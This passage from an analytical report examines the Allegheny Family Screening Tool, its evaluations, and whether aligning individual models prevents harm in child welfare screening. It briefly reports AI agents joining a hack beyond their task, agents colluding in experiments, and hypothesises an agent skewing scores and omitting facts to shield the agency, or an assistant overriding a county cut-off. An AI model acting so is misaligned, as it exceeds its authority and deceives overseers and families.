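| Investigated, and no allegation confirmed | 248 | 202 | 217 | 178 |

Every rate fell by a statistically significant amount. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably made both Black and White children better off. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, because a county that simply investigated fewer families would normally miss more children. However, each measure has a weakness.

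The count of missed children falls whenever courts remove fewer children, regardless of what screeners do. In the researchers' data, a removal followed 5.4% of GPS referrals between 2010 and 2019. The rate was 4.7% from 2015 onwards, which implies about 6.3% in the earlier years. The removal rate therefore fell by about a quarter, while missed cases fell by 11% for Black children and 22% for White children. CPS referrals cannot serve as a comparison because the county investigates every one.

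The rate of needless investigations, meaning those that end without a removal, is measured against all referrals, so it falls whenever the county investigates fewer families. For Black children, these investigations fell by 16 per 1,000 referrals, while all investigations fell by about 40 per 1,000, if the two sets of figures cover the same referrals. A smaller share of the remaining investigations then ended in a removal. That would usually suggest worse targeting, but it could equally mean that courts had become less willing to separate Black families, and removal data alone can't show which.

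The improvement is larger when measured by confirmed allegations, although the developers had acknowledged that confirmed findings are poorly defined for GPS referrals. The share of investigations that confirmed nothing fell among GPS referrals but rose by about ten percentage points among CPS referrals over the same period, so a general trend towards confirming more allegations cannot explain the GPS fall. The CPS rise also shows how much this measure can change for reasons unrelated to the tool.

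Among high-scoring referrals, the county missed fewer children but carried out more investigations that led to no removal. Among the rest, such investigations fell and missed cases stayed about the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool could have done net harm only if the harm from the extra investigations of high-scoring families outweighed all these gains combined. They think this unlikely, because a high-scoring family may receive useful services even if no child is removed, and because they see no reason why an investigation would hurt such a family more than another. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much an investigation harms a family, which they acknowledge they do not know.

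### The county's evaluations and a study of 121 counties

Allegheny County commissioned an evaluation of the tool's first 17 months, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince projected the pre-launch trends forward and compared them with what happened after the launch. They counted an investigation as accurate if the agency took further action, and a closed referral as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

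The Allegheny County evaluation found mixed results on accuracy. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it suggests that decisions to investigate became more accurate, especially for White children, but it had limited power to detect effects. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* called the results somewhat disappointing for people who had hoped for a larger gain in accuracy, but noted that they did not support fears of wider racial disparities. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the methods as strong but less robust than a randomised trial.

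The second evaluation covers the LASSO model that replaced the original. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) looked at whether screeners investigated more of the "higher risk" children, and whether later referrals and removals fell. If "higher risk" means a high score, the investigation measure is a weak test, because screeners would appear to improve by following the tool even where it was wrong. The county's claim that racial differences shrank also comes from this evaluation.

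The 2023 evaluation treats fewer removals as a better outcome, while in Northampton County, researchers took more removals among the highest-risk children as a sign of better targeting. Both readings can be right, since early help may prevent some removals and closer attention may lead to others that were overdue. The number of removals alone therefore cannot show whether a tool works.

Eiermann (2024) studied predictive tools that staff used after an investigation had begun, using data from more than a million investigations in 121 counties. When counties adopted such tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among high-risk children and those from poorer families. Children were no less likely to have another confirmed finding later, and the effects varied by county.

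These are the least encouraging results from the larger studies. A tool that improved safety should have reduced later maltreatment, though confirmed findings are an imperfect measure of it. The rise among poorer families fits critics' fear that the tools single out poor families, but it could also mean that investigators overlooked less maltreatment. The study concerns a later stage than hotline screening, so it does not contradict the Colorado trial.

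### The dispute over net benefit

NCCPR (2019), the blog of an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, responded to a commentator who had cited the first Allegheny evaluation. It argued that predictive models confuse poverty with neglect and have "enormously high rates of false positives". False positives are common if the term means investigations that don't lead to a removal within six months. Even after Allegheny County adopted the tool, about 400 of every 1,000 GPS referrals there led to such an investigation.

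However, the rate was slightly higher when screeners worked without a score, so the figure is a stronger objection to how the agency works than to the tool. Erin Dalton of Allegheny County takes the same view, and told StateScoop that the tools help workers make less biased decisions than "gut alone". Some critics would reply that doing better than gut judgment is too low a standard. According to StateScoop, a United Nations report found that more than 75% of children removed from their parents in the United States enter foster care because of alleged neglect, which often stems from poor housing, hunger or lack of medical care. If those families mainly need money and services, a tool could choose more accurately which of them to investigate without meeting their needs. The trials cannot resolve this disagreement because they compared an agency with a score to the same agency without one.

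Grimon and Mills make the most explicit case for a net benefit. They estimate that the tool kept about 20 children out of the group with the worst harm. At a public cost of at least $62,500 for each maltreated child, that would save $1.25 million, against about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. The calculation depends on the unplanned test of the worst-off 1%, and the researchers acknowledge that many of those children may already have suffered maltreatment. They say a quarter of the saving would still exceed the cost, which is correct by a narrow margin.

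That margin leaves out the families' distress. Grimon and Mills note that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, but they did not measure this. Although the total number of investigations stayed the same, total distress could have risen if the score shifted investigations towards families who suffer more from them, such as parents whom the agency has investigated several times before.

The AFST's developers have been closely involved in much of this research. Rittenhouse and colleagues include two of them, who disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, but their trial belongs to a research programme that the AFST's developers lead. The developers' centre supplied the scores and the random assignments, and a coding error there left some of the assignments not fully random.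 The researchers adjusted for the error and found the two groups well balanced. The Douglas County trial was the most independent and found the least, but its weak design is enough to explain that.

The published results are also reasons not to treat every tool alike. The high-risk protocol probably accounts for much of the narrower racial gap in Allegheny County, whereas Grimon and Mills found benefits in a Colorado county with no such default. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have chosen more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. The Allegheny County and Colorado findings come from different uses of a score, though Brodsky presents both as support for predictive risk models in general. The researchers in Allegheny County warn other agencies not to assume that the results will carry over.

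### Which harms researchers have measured

The studies cover the four kinds of harm very unevenly.

| Kind of harm | What researchers measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| A needless investigation or removal | Investigations that led to no removal or confirmed allegation, in Allegheny County | Screeners before August 2016 |
| A child in danger whom the agency misses | Hospital visits in Colorado | Teams without a score |
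| | Removals after a closed referral, in Allegheny County | Screeners before August 2016 |
| | Later referrals in Northampton County | Supervisors without a score |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Gaps in investigations and removals, and unwarranted disparity in screening, in Allegheny County | Screeners before August 2016 |
| | Gaps in investigations in Colorado, with 170 Black children | Teams without a score |
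| A decision that a family cannot contest | Nothing | No comparison |

The evidence is strongest on children whose maltreatment was missed, because the hospital records do not depend on the agency's own judgment. The evidence on needless investigations is weaker. Allegheny County DHS says the tool is partly meant to reduce intrusive investigations of families where maltreatment is unlikely, but the available counts show only how an investigation ended. If an investigator visits the two brothers and finds nothing wrong, the visit counts as a false positive, whether their mother forgets it within a week or stops taking the boys to the doctor for fear of another report.

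Every comparison in the table is with the same agency working without a score. That is the right baseline for a county deciding whether to switch its tool off, but a county choosing between designs needs to compare its tool with alternatives, such as a model without the permanent markers that the American Civil Liberties Union's auditors tested, or a display that shows each child's score. No trial has compared two versions of a tool, or a tool with spending the same money on more investigators.

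## Would aligning each model prevent such harm?

Under model-level alignment, the strategy of making AI safe one model at a time, an agency would keep its risk score but use a better-behaved model. The trials cannot show what would happen if it did.

By that strategy's standard, the AFST is already aligned in a modest way, because it behaves as specified. If families or children still come to harm because of how the county screens referrals, the case seems to count against relying on alignment alone. The argument has four steps:

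1. A model that behaves as specified does the job its designers gave it, so it is aligned with what they intend.
2. What happens to a family also depends on decisions outside the model, such as what to predict, which records to collect, where to set the cut-off and how staff use the score.
3. Those decisions can combine to harm a child or a family in a way that nobody specified, even if the model and every other component behave as specified.
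4. Aligning the model is therefore not sufficient to prevent such harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one example is enough to establish the third premise. For the same reason, the conclusion establishes little. A sound ladder is not sufficient to prevent falls either, and a ladder maker can accept this and keep making sound ladders. The argument matters for AI only if replacing the model with an ideal one would still leave a good deal of harm.

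Applying the argument to child welfare screening is an inference, since no published work appears to do so. Writers on alignment take their examples from policing, markets and self-driving cars, while studies of the AFST mostly cover its accuracy and fairness.

### An ideal model in the same place

One way to test the inference is to imagine replacing only the model. In one case, the county installs a model that predicts removals as well as the same records allow, with no hidden aim and no faults. In the other, it installs a capable assistant that can talk to staff and whose goal is the welfare of children and families. Neither system has the authority to change the county's rules.

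| Source of harm | Ideal predictor of removals | Capable assistant that aims at children's and families' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The target is removal, not danger | Remains, because the model learns any unevenness in past removals more exactly | Shrinks if the assistant points out the difference and someone acts on it |
| The records mainly cover people who use public services | Remains | Shrinks if it asks callers about what the records lack |
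| Closed referrals have no outcome | Remains | Mostly remains, though it can recommend visiting some low-scoring families |
| Investigation is the default from a score of 18 | Remains, because the county chose the cut-off | Remains unless the county changes the rule |
| Staff misread or ignore scores | Partly remains, because staff can override a right score | Shrinks if it explains itself well, but grows if staff stop checking it |
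| The agency suffers more from a missed child than from a needless visit | Remains | Remains |

The harm can remain but change in size. In the invented example of groups A and B, each group has 1,000 children, and 100 in each suffer serious harm. Using the crude model, the county investigated all of group A and none of group B. If the county could predict removals perfectly, which no set of records would allow, it could visit only the children whom a court would remove.

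| Across both groups | Crude model | Perfect foresight of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 1,000 | 172 |
| Unharmed children investigated | 900 | 72 |
| Harmed children never visited | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed children removed | 60 | 100 |
| Unharmed children removed | 54 | 72 |

The better model spares 828 unharmed children an investigation and gets 40 more harmed children out of danger. It still misses half the harmed children, and it leads to 18 more needless removals, because once investigators start investigating group B, courts remove some unharmed children there as well as harmed ones.

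An ideal model would also do little where staff seldom act on its scores, which Eiermann and colleagues found was the case in Douglas County. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha describe the opposite problem at a child welfare agency they observed for two years. Caseworkers there had to feed information to several algorithms and then do extra work to repair the decisions and procedures that the algorithms disrupted. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

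The test is somewhat artificial, since a county with a near-perfect predictor would probably change its rules too. It might stop investigating families with scores of 18, or let staff override the model less often. But those would be changes to the system that people would have to make.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used a similar test to describe what they call structural risk. Analysts had mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone acts unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Either danger would shrink if one person, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, behaved differently. A risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking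 what set off the snow.

One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, so better vision would not have saved the victim. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

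Child welfare screening fits this description only in part. Fear of blame is structural, because anyone hired to replace an overcautious screener would face the same headlines. But the cut-off of 18 is a rule that identifiable officials chose and could change. Commenting on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Using the word for everything about the AFST would understate the county's responsibility.

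*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by accountability. In one of its six types, diffusion of responsibility, no single group is accountable for the technology. The other five cover effects that are bigger or worse than the makers expected, makers who knowingly tolerate harm, and deliberate harm by criminals or by states. Allegheny County ordered the AFST and set the rules for its use. If the tool did widespread harm, that harm would probably belong with effects that are worse than expected.

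Critch and Russell's story about diffused responsibility resembles the child welfare case. In the story, a free algorithm predicts whether someone is likely to be arrested within a year. Employers use it to reject applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders lose work, and some of them turn to theft. Police use it to choose suspects, and news of the arrests feeds into later predictions. Nobody runs the whole loop, and regulators struggle to stop it because the data are public. Allegheny County is in a better position because a single agency controls the score and hides it from investigators.

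Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone. They give an example of misuse, the phishing email, which is itself a regular email that links to a malicious web page. The model never sees that page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The AFST also lacks context, because its data don't show that a grandmother has moved in with the two brothers.

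However, the essay gives only limited support for the argument about child welfare, because the county isn't misusing the tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their reasoning applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also say that aligning models is not useless. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. The AFST supports this view, since dropping the permanent markers that the ACLU's auditors objected to would change the model, while showing staff each child's score would change only the display.

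### Aligned parts in a harmful whole

Großmann (2026) gives the most direct recent statement of the view in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, writing that alignment "does not compose". Aligned models can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can do harm when it interacts with people and institutions, so developers would have to establish alignment again at each level.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments with groups of AI agents. In one that Großmann cites, groups of models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude achieved business goals better than single models did, but their solutions were less ethical. In another, agents that shared a cooperative goal began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise warns that agents which seem aligned in isolation may collude after repeated contact.

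Großmann concedes that none of the experiments showed that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups may have brought out existing flaws. The AFST is a clearer example in this respect because a weighted sum cannot conceal bad intentions.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, look for the problem in the organisation that uses the model. An AI system that perfectly serves its operator can still have bad results if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They describe how a social media user's wish for real connection is converted into a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, and finally quarterly revenue. Child welfare screening has a comparable chain, from a worry about whether a boy is safe to a household score or a notice, though nobody profits from it in the same way. Each conversion is made for a reason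 but drops part of the original question.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to run them, and that AI could weaken this tie by taking over the work. This could happen even if every AI system followed its own local specification. Bureaucracies are one of their examples, since officials apply rules with discretion and can refuse orders. The Allegheny County screener who wanted to close a referral that scored 20, because the child was already in custody, was using that kind of discretion.

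*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios and describes them as all assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The child welfare case does not depend on that assumption, because the AFST is simple and has been in use for ten years. But the case is poor evidence that people are losing control to machines, because the county has kept staff in charge of the decision and was needlessly investigating some families long before it had a score.

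### What the model has to be aligned with

An alignment researcher could reject the premise that no component is misaligned. The county cares about danger to children, but its developers trained the model to predict removal from the home. On this view, the model is a textbook case of misalignment because it learned a proxy for the real goal, so the case doesn't show that alignment would fail to prevent such harm.

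The objection is correct if alignment means fit with human values. Kulveit and colleagues use the word in roughly that sense, to mean how far a system satisfies what people want, and apply it to societies as well as machines. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Großmann cites, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as different things a model could be aligned with, and whether the AFST counts as aligned depends on which of these is meant.

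| What the model must fit | Is a working AFST aligned? | Is the choice of removal a misalignment? | Would alignment be sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' instructions, to predict removals | Yes | No | No |
| The county's purpose, to find children in danger and leave other families alone | Only roughly | Yes | No, because cut-offs, staff and incentives can still cause harm |
| The values of everyone affected, including parents and children | Not fully | Yes | Only if others act on the model's objections |
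| Good results from the whole screening system | Not if it causes avoidable harm | Yes | Yes, by definition |

If the model must fit the county's purpose, the objection applies to the choice of target but not to the cut-off. The two hypothetical agencies used different cut-offs with the same calibrated model, which predicted danger itself, so the target did not cause their needless investigations or their failures to investigate children in danger.

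In the broadest sense of the word, alignment is enough to prevent such harm, because any avoidable harm counts as a failure of alignment. But developers could then no longer establish alignment by training and testing a model, since it would also depend on whether the county employs enough investigators. Großmann makes a related objection that if a bad outcome is enough to prove misalignment, people can use the word to explain any failure after the fact. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people would have called the system aligned at the time, and might call it misaligned later if transformers did great harm. Großmann therefore wants the standard fixed in advance.

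The AFST's developers said they would have liked to model latent risk, but the tool predicts removal, so the mismatch can be identified without hindsight. An alignment researcher can therefore fairly call the choice of target an alignment problem. The argument that alignment is insufficient then has to rely more on cut-offs, staff and incentives. This weakens the argument, because the evidence on how incentives affect screening is among the least solid in the whole case.

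### An assistant that could object

Unlike a regression, a capable assistant might detect that the score's target is wrong. In the brothers' case, it could tell the screener that the score reflects how courts have treated similar families, and suggest asking the teacher who looks after the boys in the evening. It could tell managers that a high-risk label predicts later injuries less well for Black children. If it did so reliably, a property of the model would be improving the rest of the system. The substitution test with an ideal predictor overlooks this effect.

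Aligning each model would not prevent some of the harm, because the necessary facts are missing. Suppose a county closes 500 referrals and never hears of those children again. Its records would be the same whether 10 or 50 of them were in danger, so even the most capable and best-aligned assistant would give the same estimate in either case. It could report that the number is unknown and recommend visiting a random sample, but the county would have to send someone to make the visits.

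Some of the assistant's warnings will also be wrong. Suppose 4 of 80 screening decisions in a day rest on a misleading score, and the assistant catches 3 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 76, staff will see about 11 warnings, of which only 3 are right. After a few weeks they may well ignore them all, as the Douglas County teams ignored scores that didn't fit their view.

Even a correct objection prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and years of objections to the AFST have had mixed results. Screeners' doubts about the re-referral score helped persuade the developers to drop it, but the ACLU's auditors had received no response to their findings by the time they published. An assistant could object earlier than an auditor, during the call, but it would have no more power over the high-risk protocol. If it were given that power and moved the cut-off because it judged needless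 investigations to be worse than the county thinks, it would be making a public decision that no voter or official had approved.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that AI may weaken the ability of people and institutions to detect, contest and correct mistakes, so that even a modest error rate in a model becomes a weakness of the whole institution. An assistant that raises good objections would help screeners catch and correct mistakes, but it would not help parents who never learn that a score exists.

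Aligning each model would prevent such harm only if alignment means that the model understands what people value and speaks up for it, and only if the institution listens. A model that merely follows its developers' instructions would not prevent the harm, because it has no reason to question them.

### Benefits, and harm that came before the score

The measured benefits in Colorado and Allegheny County weaken the case for using the AFST as a warning, because they make it harder to argue that the remaining harm is large. They do not refute the claim that aligning a model is insufficient.

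A stronger version of this objection is that much of the harm has little to do with the model. Racial gaps, patchy records and fear of blame all existed before 2016, and removing the model would leave them in place. It is odd to complain that aligning a model would not remove harms that exist without it. The argument that alignment would not prevent harm is stronger for effects that require a score, such as a household getting the high-risk notice because of one older child's score. Nobody has counted how many families have been needlessly investigated for such reasons.

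The good results also give some support to one part of the argument, that a model's effects depend heavily on where in its process an agency uses it. Counties that used similar models got different results, though they also differ in many other ways. In Allegheny County, much of the narrowing of the racial gap probably came from a rule about what to do with the score.

### Models that misbehave by themselves

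Alignment can still be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Großmann, one of the strongest sceptics of alignment in this debate, still considers it an important form of risk control, and opens with a case in which the models themselves were the problem. According to the evaluation group METR, AI agents took part in hacking the company Hugging Face even though they had recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one noted that other agents were taking part too.

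Suppose the county replaced the AFST with a capable agent that had learned to protect the agency from criticism, and that this agent also prepared the case summaries. It could raise the scores of families whose children might end up in the news, and leave out whatever would make a screener doubt the result. A regression could never do that, which limits what we can learn from the AFST. When a fault corrupted the AFST's scores, staff did fairly well because the underlying records were still correct. They would not have that protection if they relied on the agent's summaries of those records.

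This objection holds under every definition of alignment. It grows stronger as a model takes over more of the work, because fewer independent people and records are then available for catching its mistakes.

### Language models in child welfare work

Child welfare agencies have started to use language models, mostly for paperwork. Schwartz (2026), in *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare*, reports on a meeting of state and local agencies in late 2025. None wanted to copy the AFST. They agreed to begin with low-risk tasks, such as finding the right policy, and thought government was not ready to use AI to identify the children in greatest danger. Indiana's Department of Child Services has had a policy, *Use of AI Assisted Work*, on staff use of approved AI tools since March 2026.

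Arizona's tool is the simplest. A worker asks a question in ordinary language, and the tool finds the relevant passage of the agency's manual and quotes it word for word. If the question is how to drug test a parent, the tool first checks whether the worker means a parent, a child or an employee. According to Schwartz, the tool became less accurate for a time after the agency switched to a newer model, and staff had to test it and adjust its instructions. A tool built on a language model may therefore stop behaving as specified when the model is upgraded.

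The Arizona tool also shows the limits of aligning a model with its instructions. Even if it finds the right passage every time, its effect on a parent depends on the rules in the manual, and it would help staff follow a harsh rule as faithfully as a sensible one.

Other tools write part of the record. Washington, D.C., is testing one that turns photographs of handwritten notes into typed summaries, and its agency has developed another that reads court orders and drafts requests for the services they require. Fairfax County, Virginia, uses a program called Beam Notes to draft case notes. The program cut the time spent entering case narratives by 51% in a pilot with 40 staff, and the county has since extended it to another 150 staff. Families must consent, and staff must check every note. One caseworker said families liked having a record of what they had said.

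In Britain, 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools, according to CARE (2026), which cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 authorities in England and Scotland during 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Almost all the social workers saw real benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. But one described a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned, as Social Work Today reports.

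A false statement of that kind is a component failure, so it is a reason to want better models but does not support the argument that harm can arise without a failed component. Even a small error rate adds up over a long file. If 1 note in 200 contains a serious false statement, and errors are independent, a family with 100 notes has a 39% chance of at least one. If reviewers catch four out of five such errors, the chance that at least one remains is about 10%. Careful review is therefore important, but it uses some of the time that the tool saves. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) notes that social workers carry the responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance.

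Harm could also occur when every tool works as intended. Suppose the brothers' teacher says that their mother "seemed drunk" at the school gate on two afternoons. A transcription tool records the words exactly. A summary tool shortens them to "school reports two incidents of apparent intoxication". A year later, another tool writes "previous concerns about alcohol" in a one-page history for a new caseworker. Each version is a fair shortening of the one before, but the last omits the teacher's uncertainty and the fact that the only source was one person at a school gate. This example is invented, and no published study appears to have followed a statement through such a chain.

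Language models could also turn written notes into data for a risk score. According to Schwartz, a University of Michigan team found that a small model running on ordinary hardware agreed almost perfectly with expert readers about whether case notes mentioned certain problems. Agreement was between 0.93 and 0.96 on three of four tests, where 1 is perfect. This might give a screening tool the details of a call, which the AFST lacks. But the experts and the model judged only what the notes said, not whether it was true, so even a model that read the notes perfectly would pass their mistakes into the score.

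*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes what this could lead to if welfare agencies used many interacting AI agents. The agents might develop shared patterns of behavior that amounted to a social scoring system, without anyone planning it. The scenario is set in the future, and its authors knew of no such agents in use in public welfare.

None of the published accounts of these tools reports whether a language model would flag a misleading target or a bad rule. Fairfax County measured time saved, staff satisfaction and work-life balance, and British councils' own evaluations focus on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care, according to Government Technology. An agency could test this fairly easily by giving a model old referrals with known problems, such as a score that rests on an expunged report, and counting how often it flagged them to the screener without being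 asked.

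## Safeguards that act on the whole screening system

To reduce the remaining harm, a county has to look at how the model, the rules, the staff and the families affect one another. Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have methods for studying such interactions, because these systems can cause disasters even when none of their parts has broken.

### Accidents without a broken part

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as an alternative to the common practice of tracing an accident back through a chain of events to a failed part or a careless operator. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that safety in STAMP is an emergent property, meaning that it results from interactions among people, technology and their surroundings. Testing each part separately therefore cannot establish that the system is safe.

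Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an agency, acts on a process, receives feedback and forms a picture of its state, called a process model. Many accidents happen because this model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters in the air because its process model has the spacecraft's location wrong.

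In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to public agencies. In the Netherlands, officials using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included what a wrong accusation does to a family. Child welfare records likewise leave out what a needless investigation does to a family.

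Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give the most recent statement of this approach in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is the ranking measure on which Version 2 of the AFST scores 76%.) They treat a model's alignment, fairness and accuracy as properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but do not establish that the whole system is safe. They also warn that safety measures can reduce risk but never eliminate it.

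### A hazard analysis of one decision

Leveson and John Thomas turned STAMP into a procedure called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). In Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020), an earlier version of the same course, the analyst names the losses and hazards, maps who controls what, lists the unsafe actions and works out how each could happen. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An action can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the decision to investigate a family.

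| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The county closes a referral about a child in danger |
| Taken when it creates a hazard | The county investigates an allegation that it has already ruled out |
| Taken too early, too late or in the wrong order | An investigator arrives after the child has been hurt |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The county keeps monitoring a family that has solved its problem |

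Suppose a neighbour with a grudge reports a family three times in a year, always alleging that the mother leaves her children alone at night. Each time, an investigator finds the children well cared for. When the neighbour calls again, the earlier referrals help raise the household's score to 18, and the county opens a fourth investigation by default, even though every component has worked as specified.

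The loss is that the mother, afraid of more reports, stops taking her children to the doctor. The unsafe decision is the fourth investigation. That decision results from missing feedback. The earlier findings do not reduce the referral counts in the model, and the high-risk notice does not show the screener what raised the score. One constraint would prevent the decision: investigation must not be the default if the county has ruled out the same allegation within the past year and the caller reports nothing new. A supervisor would then have to decide whether to investigate, with the earlier findings in view.

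This constraint creates a new hazard, because the fourth report may be true, or the earlier investigators may have missed something. The analyst therefore repeats the analysis on the new rule, and might add a requirement that a worker make a field screen, a short visit before the decision, within three days. Dobbe cites Leveson's advice to let operators act in small steps, and a field screen is a smaller step than a full investigation.

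There is some evidence that field screens help. Allegheny County required one for every child under seven until it launched the AFST, when it lowered the age limit. According to the ethical review that Allegheny County DHS published in 2017, the tool's developers found that screeners leaned towards closing referrals about Black children when they had to make a visit, and towards investigating them when they did not. The finding compares younger children with older ones, so age may explain part of it.

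*From Silos to Systems* notes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. But people disagree about whether a polite but needless investigation is a loss at all. STPA doesn't resolve that disagreement, so an agency using it must decide for itself and write down its answer.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost or possible harm |
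|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised introduction | Nobody knows how similar families would fare without the tool | Three trials of hotline scores, with mixed results | Some families go without something that may help |
| Independent audit with access to data | Design choices that burden one group | The ACLU audit found effects of household scoring | A good result can reassure people about harms that nobody examined |
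| Ethical review before use | Foreseeable misuse | The AFST review shaped training and access, but nobody has measured its effect on families | It can lend authority to untested claims |
| Telling families their scores | Errors that only parents can spot | None | It could warn a parent who is hurting a child |
| Correcting and expiring old records | Old events that keep raising scores | Removing permanent markers barely changed accuracy | It may erase a pattern of true reports |
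| Outcome reports to screeners | Staff who never learn of their mistakes | Aviation and healthcare use reporting systems, but nobody has tested this for risk scores | Gathering outcomes takes extra visits |
| A rule for withdrawing the tool | A tool that stays in use by default | None | Families lose any benefit the tool brought |

A trial of a hotline score is fairly easy to justify, because families in the comparison group still get the ordinary screening. A trial of services is harder to justify, because the comparison group may go without help. An early plan for Hello Baby, the county's programme for parents of newborns, would have offered intensive help to 240 high-scoring babies a year and withheld it from another 110. Michael Veale, a specialist in technology policy, reviewed the plan in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (2019).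 He suggested using babies at other hospitals for comparison, or letting families in the control group ask for a separate assessment. Withholding help is easier to justify if the county can afford to help only 240 families, since a lottery then helps as many as any other method.

Audits can become a formality. Kroll and colleagues include audits that focus on the model among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that organisations perform without asking how they make anyone safer. The ACLU's auditors avoided part of this problem by examining the display and the household rule as well as the model. A county could also bind itself to respond to its auditors, as Kentucky's agencies must respond to the panel that reviews child deaths.

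A parent who learns of a high score before the investigator arrives could coach the children or hide an injury, so an agency would do better to disclose the score after the visit. Veale adds that explanations leave the work of finding mistakes to people who may be least able to do it. Parents also need to see the records behind a score. In its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), the county says clients can view their own service records online, which would let them find some errors without knowing their score.

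Outcome reports would help most if they covered closed referrals too. An agency that tells screeners only about removals and deaths will make them more cautious. Suppose a county closes 5,000 referrals a year, visits a random 200 of those families and finds a child in danger in six. It can then estimate that 3% of the closed referrals, or about 150, were mistakes. The margin of error is wide, from about 55 to 320, but without the visits the county would have no estimate. The county would also have visited 194 families who did not need it. Staff must also trust that nobody will use the results to punish them. Dobbe notes that people avoid reporting systems when they fear the information will be used against them.

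A withdrawal rule should specify a measure, a threshold and someone with the authority to act. Child deaths are a poor measure. In the early 2010s, Allegheny County recorded about four deaths or critical injuries a year among children reported more than 50 days earlier. At that average, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one year out of nine, so a county that dropped its tool at seven would often be reacting to chance. The rule should also specify what replaces the tool. If the fall in hospital visits in Colorado was real, switching off the score there would leave some children worse off.

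### What the ethical review approved

Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill judged the AFST "ethically appropriate", provided that the county followed their recommendations. They asked the county to restrict the scores to trained staff who needed them, teach those staff about errors and bias, keep monitoring the tool, and not treat it as a chance to cut spending. They also argued that prediction is worthwhile only if the agency can then offer effective help. The county responded with three hours of training, limits on access and two outside evaluations.

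The county was less receptive on privacy. Dare and Gambrill wanted rules for using information about relatives and others who were not the main subject of a call, but the county replied that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns because screeners could already look up the same data.

The reviewers found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument. But this equates accuracy in predicting removals with accuracy in predicting danger, and the example of groups A and B showed that the two can differ. The reviewers did consider racial bias in the data, but they thought the AFST less worrying than predictive policing because a high score leads to a visit meant to discover the real risk and offer help. That defence depends on how well the visit does both.

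### Offering help instead of an investigation

A hotline score cannot help a child whom nobody reports. In half of the cases where abuse or neglect killed or seriously injured a child in Allegheny County, the agency had never received a referral, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). Hello Baby, which the county fully launched in September 2020, uses a score to offer help soon after birth.

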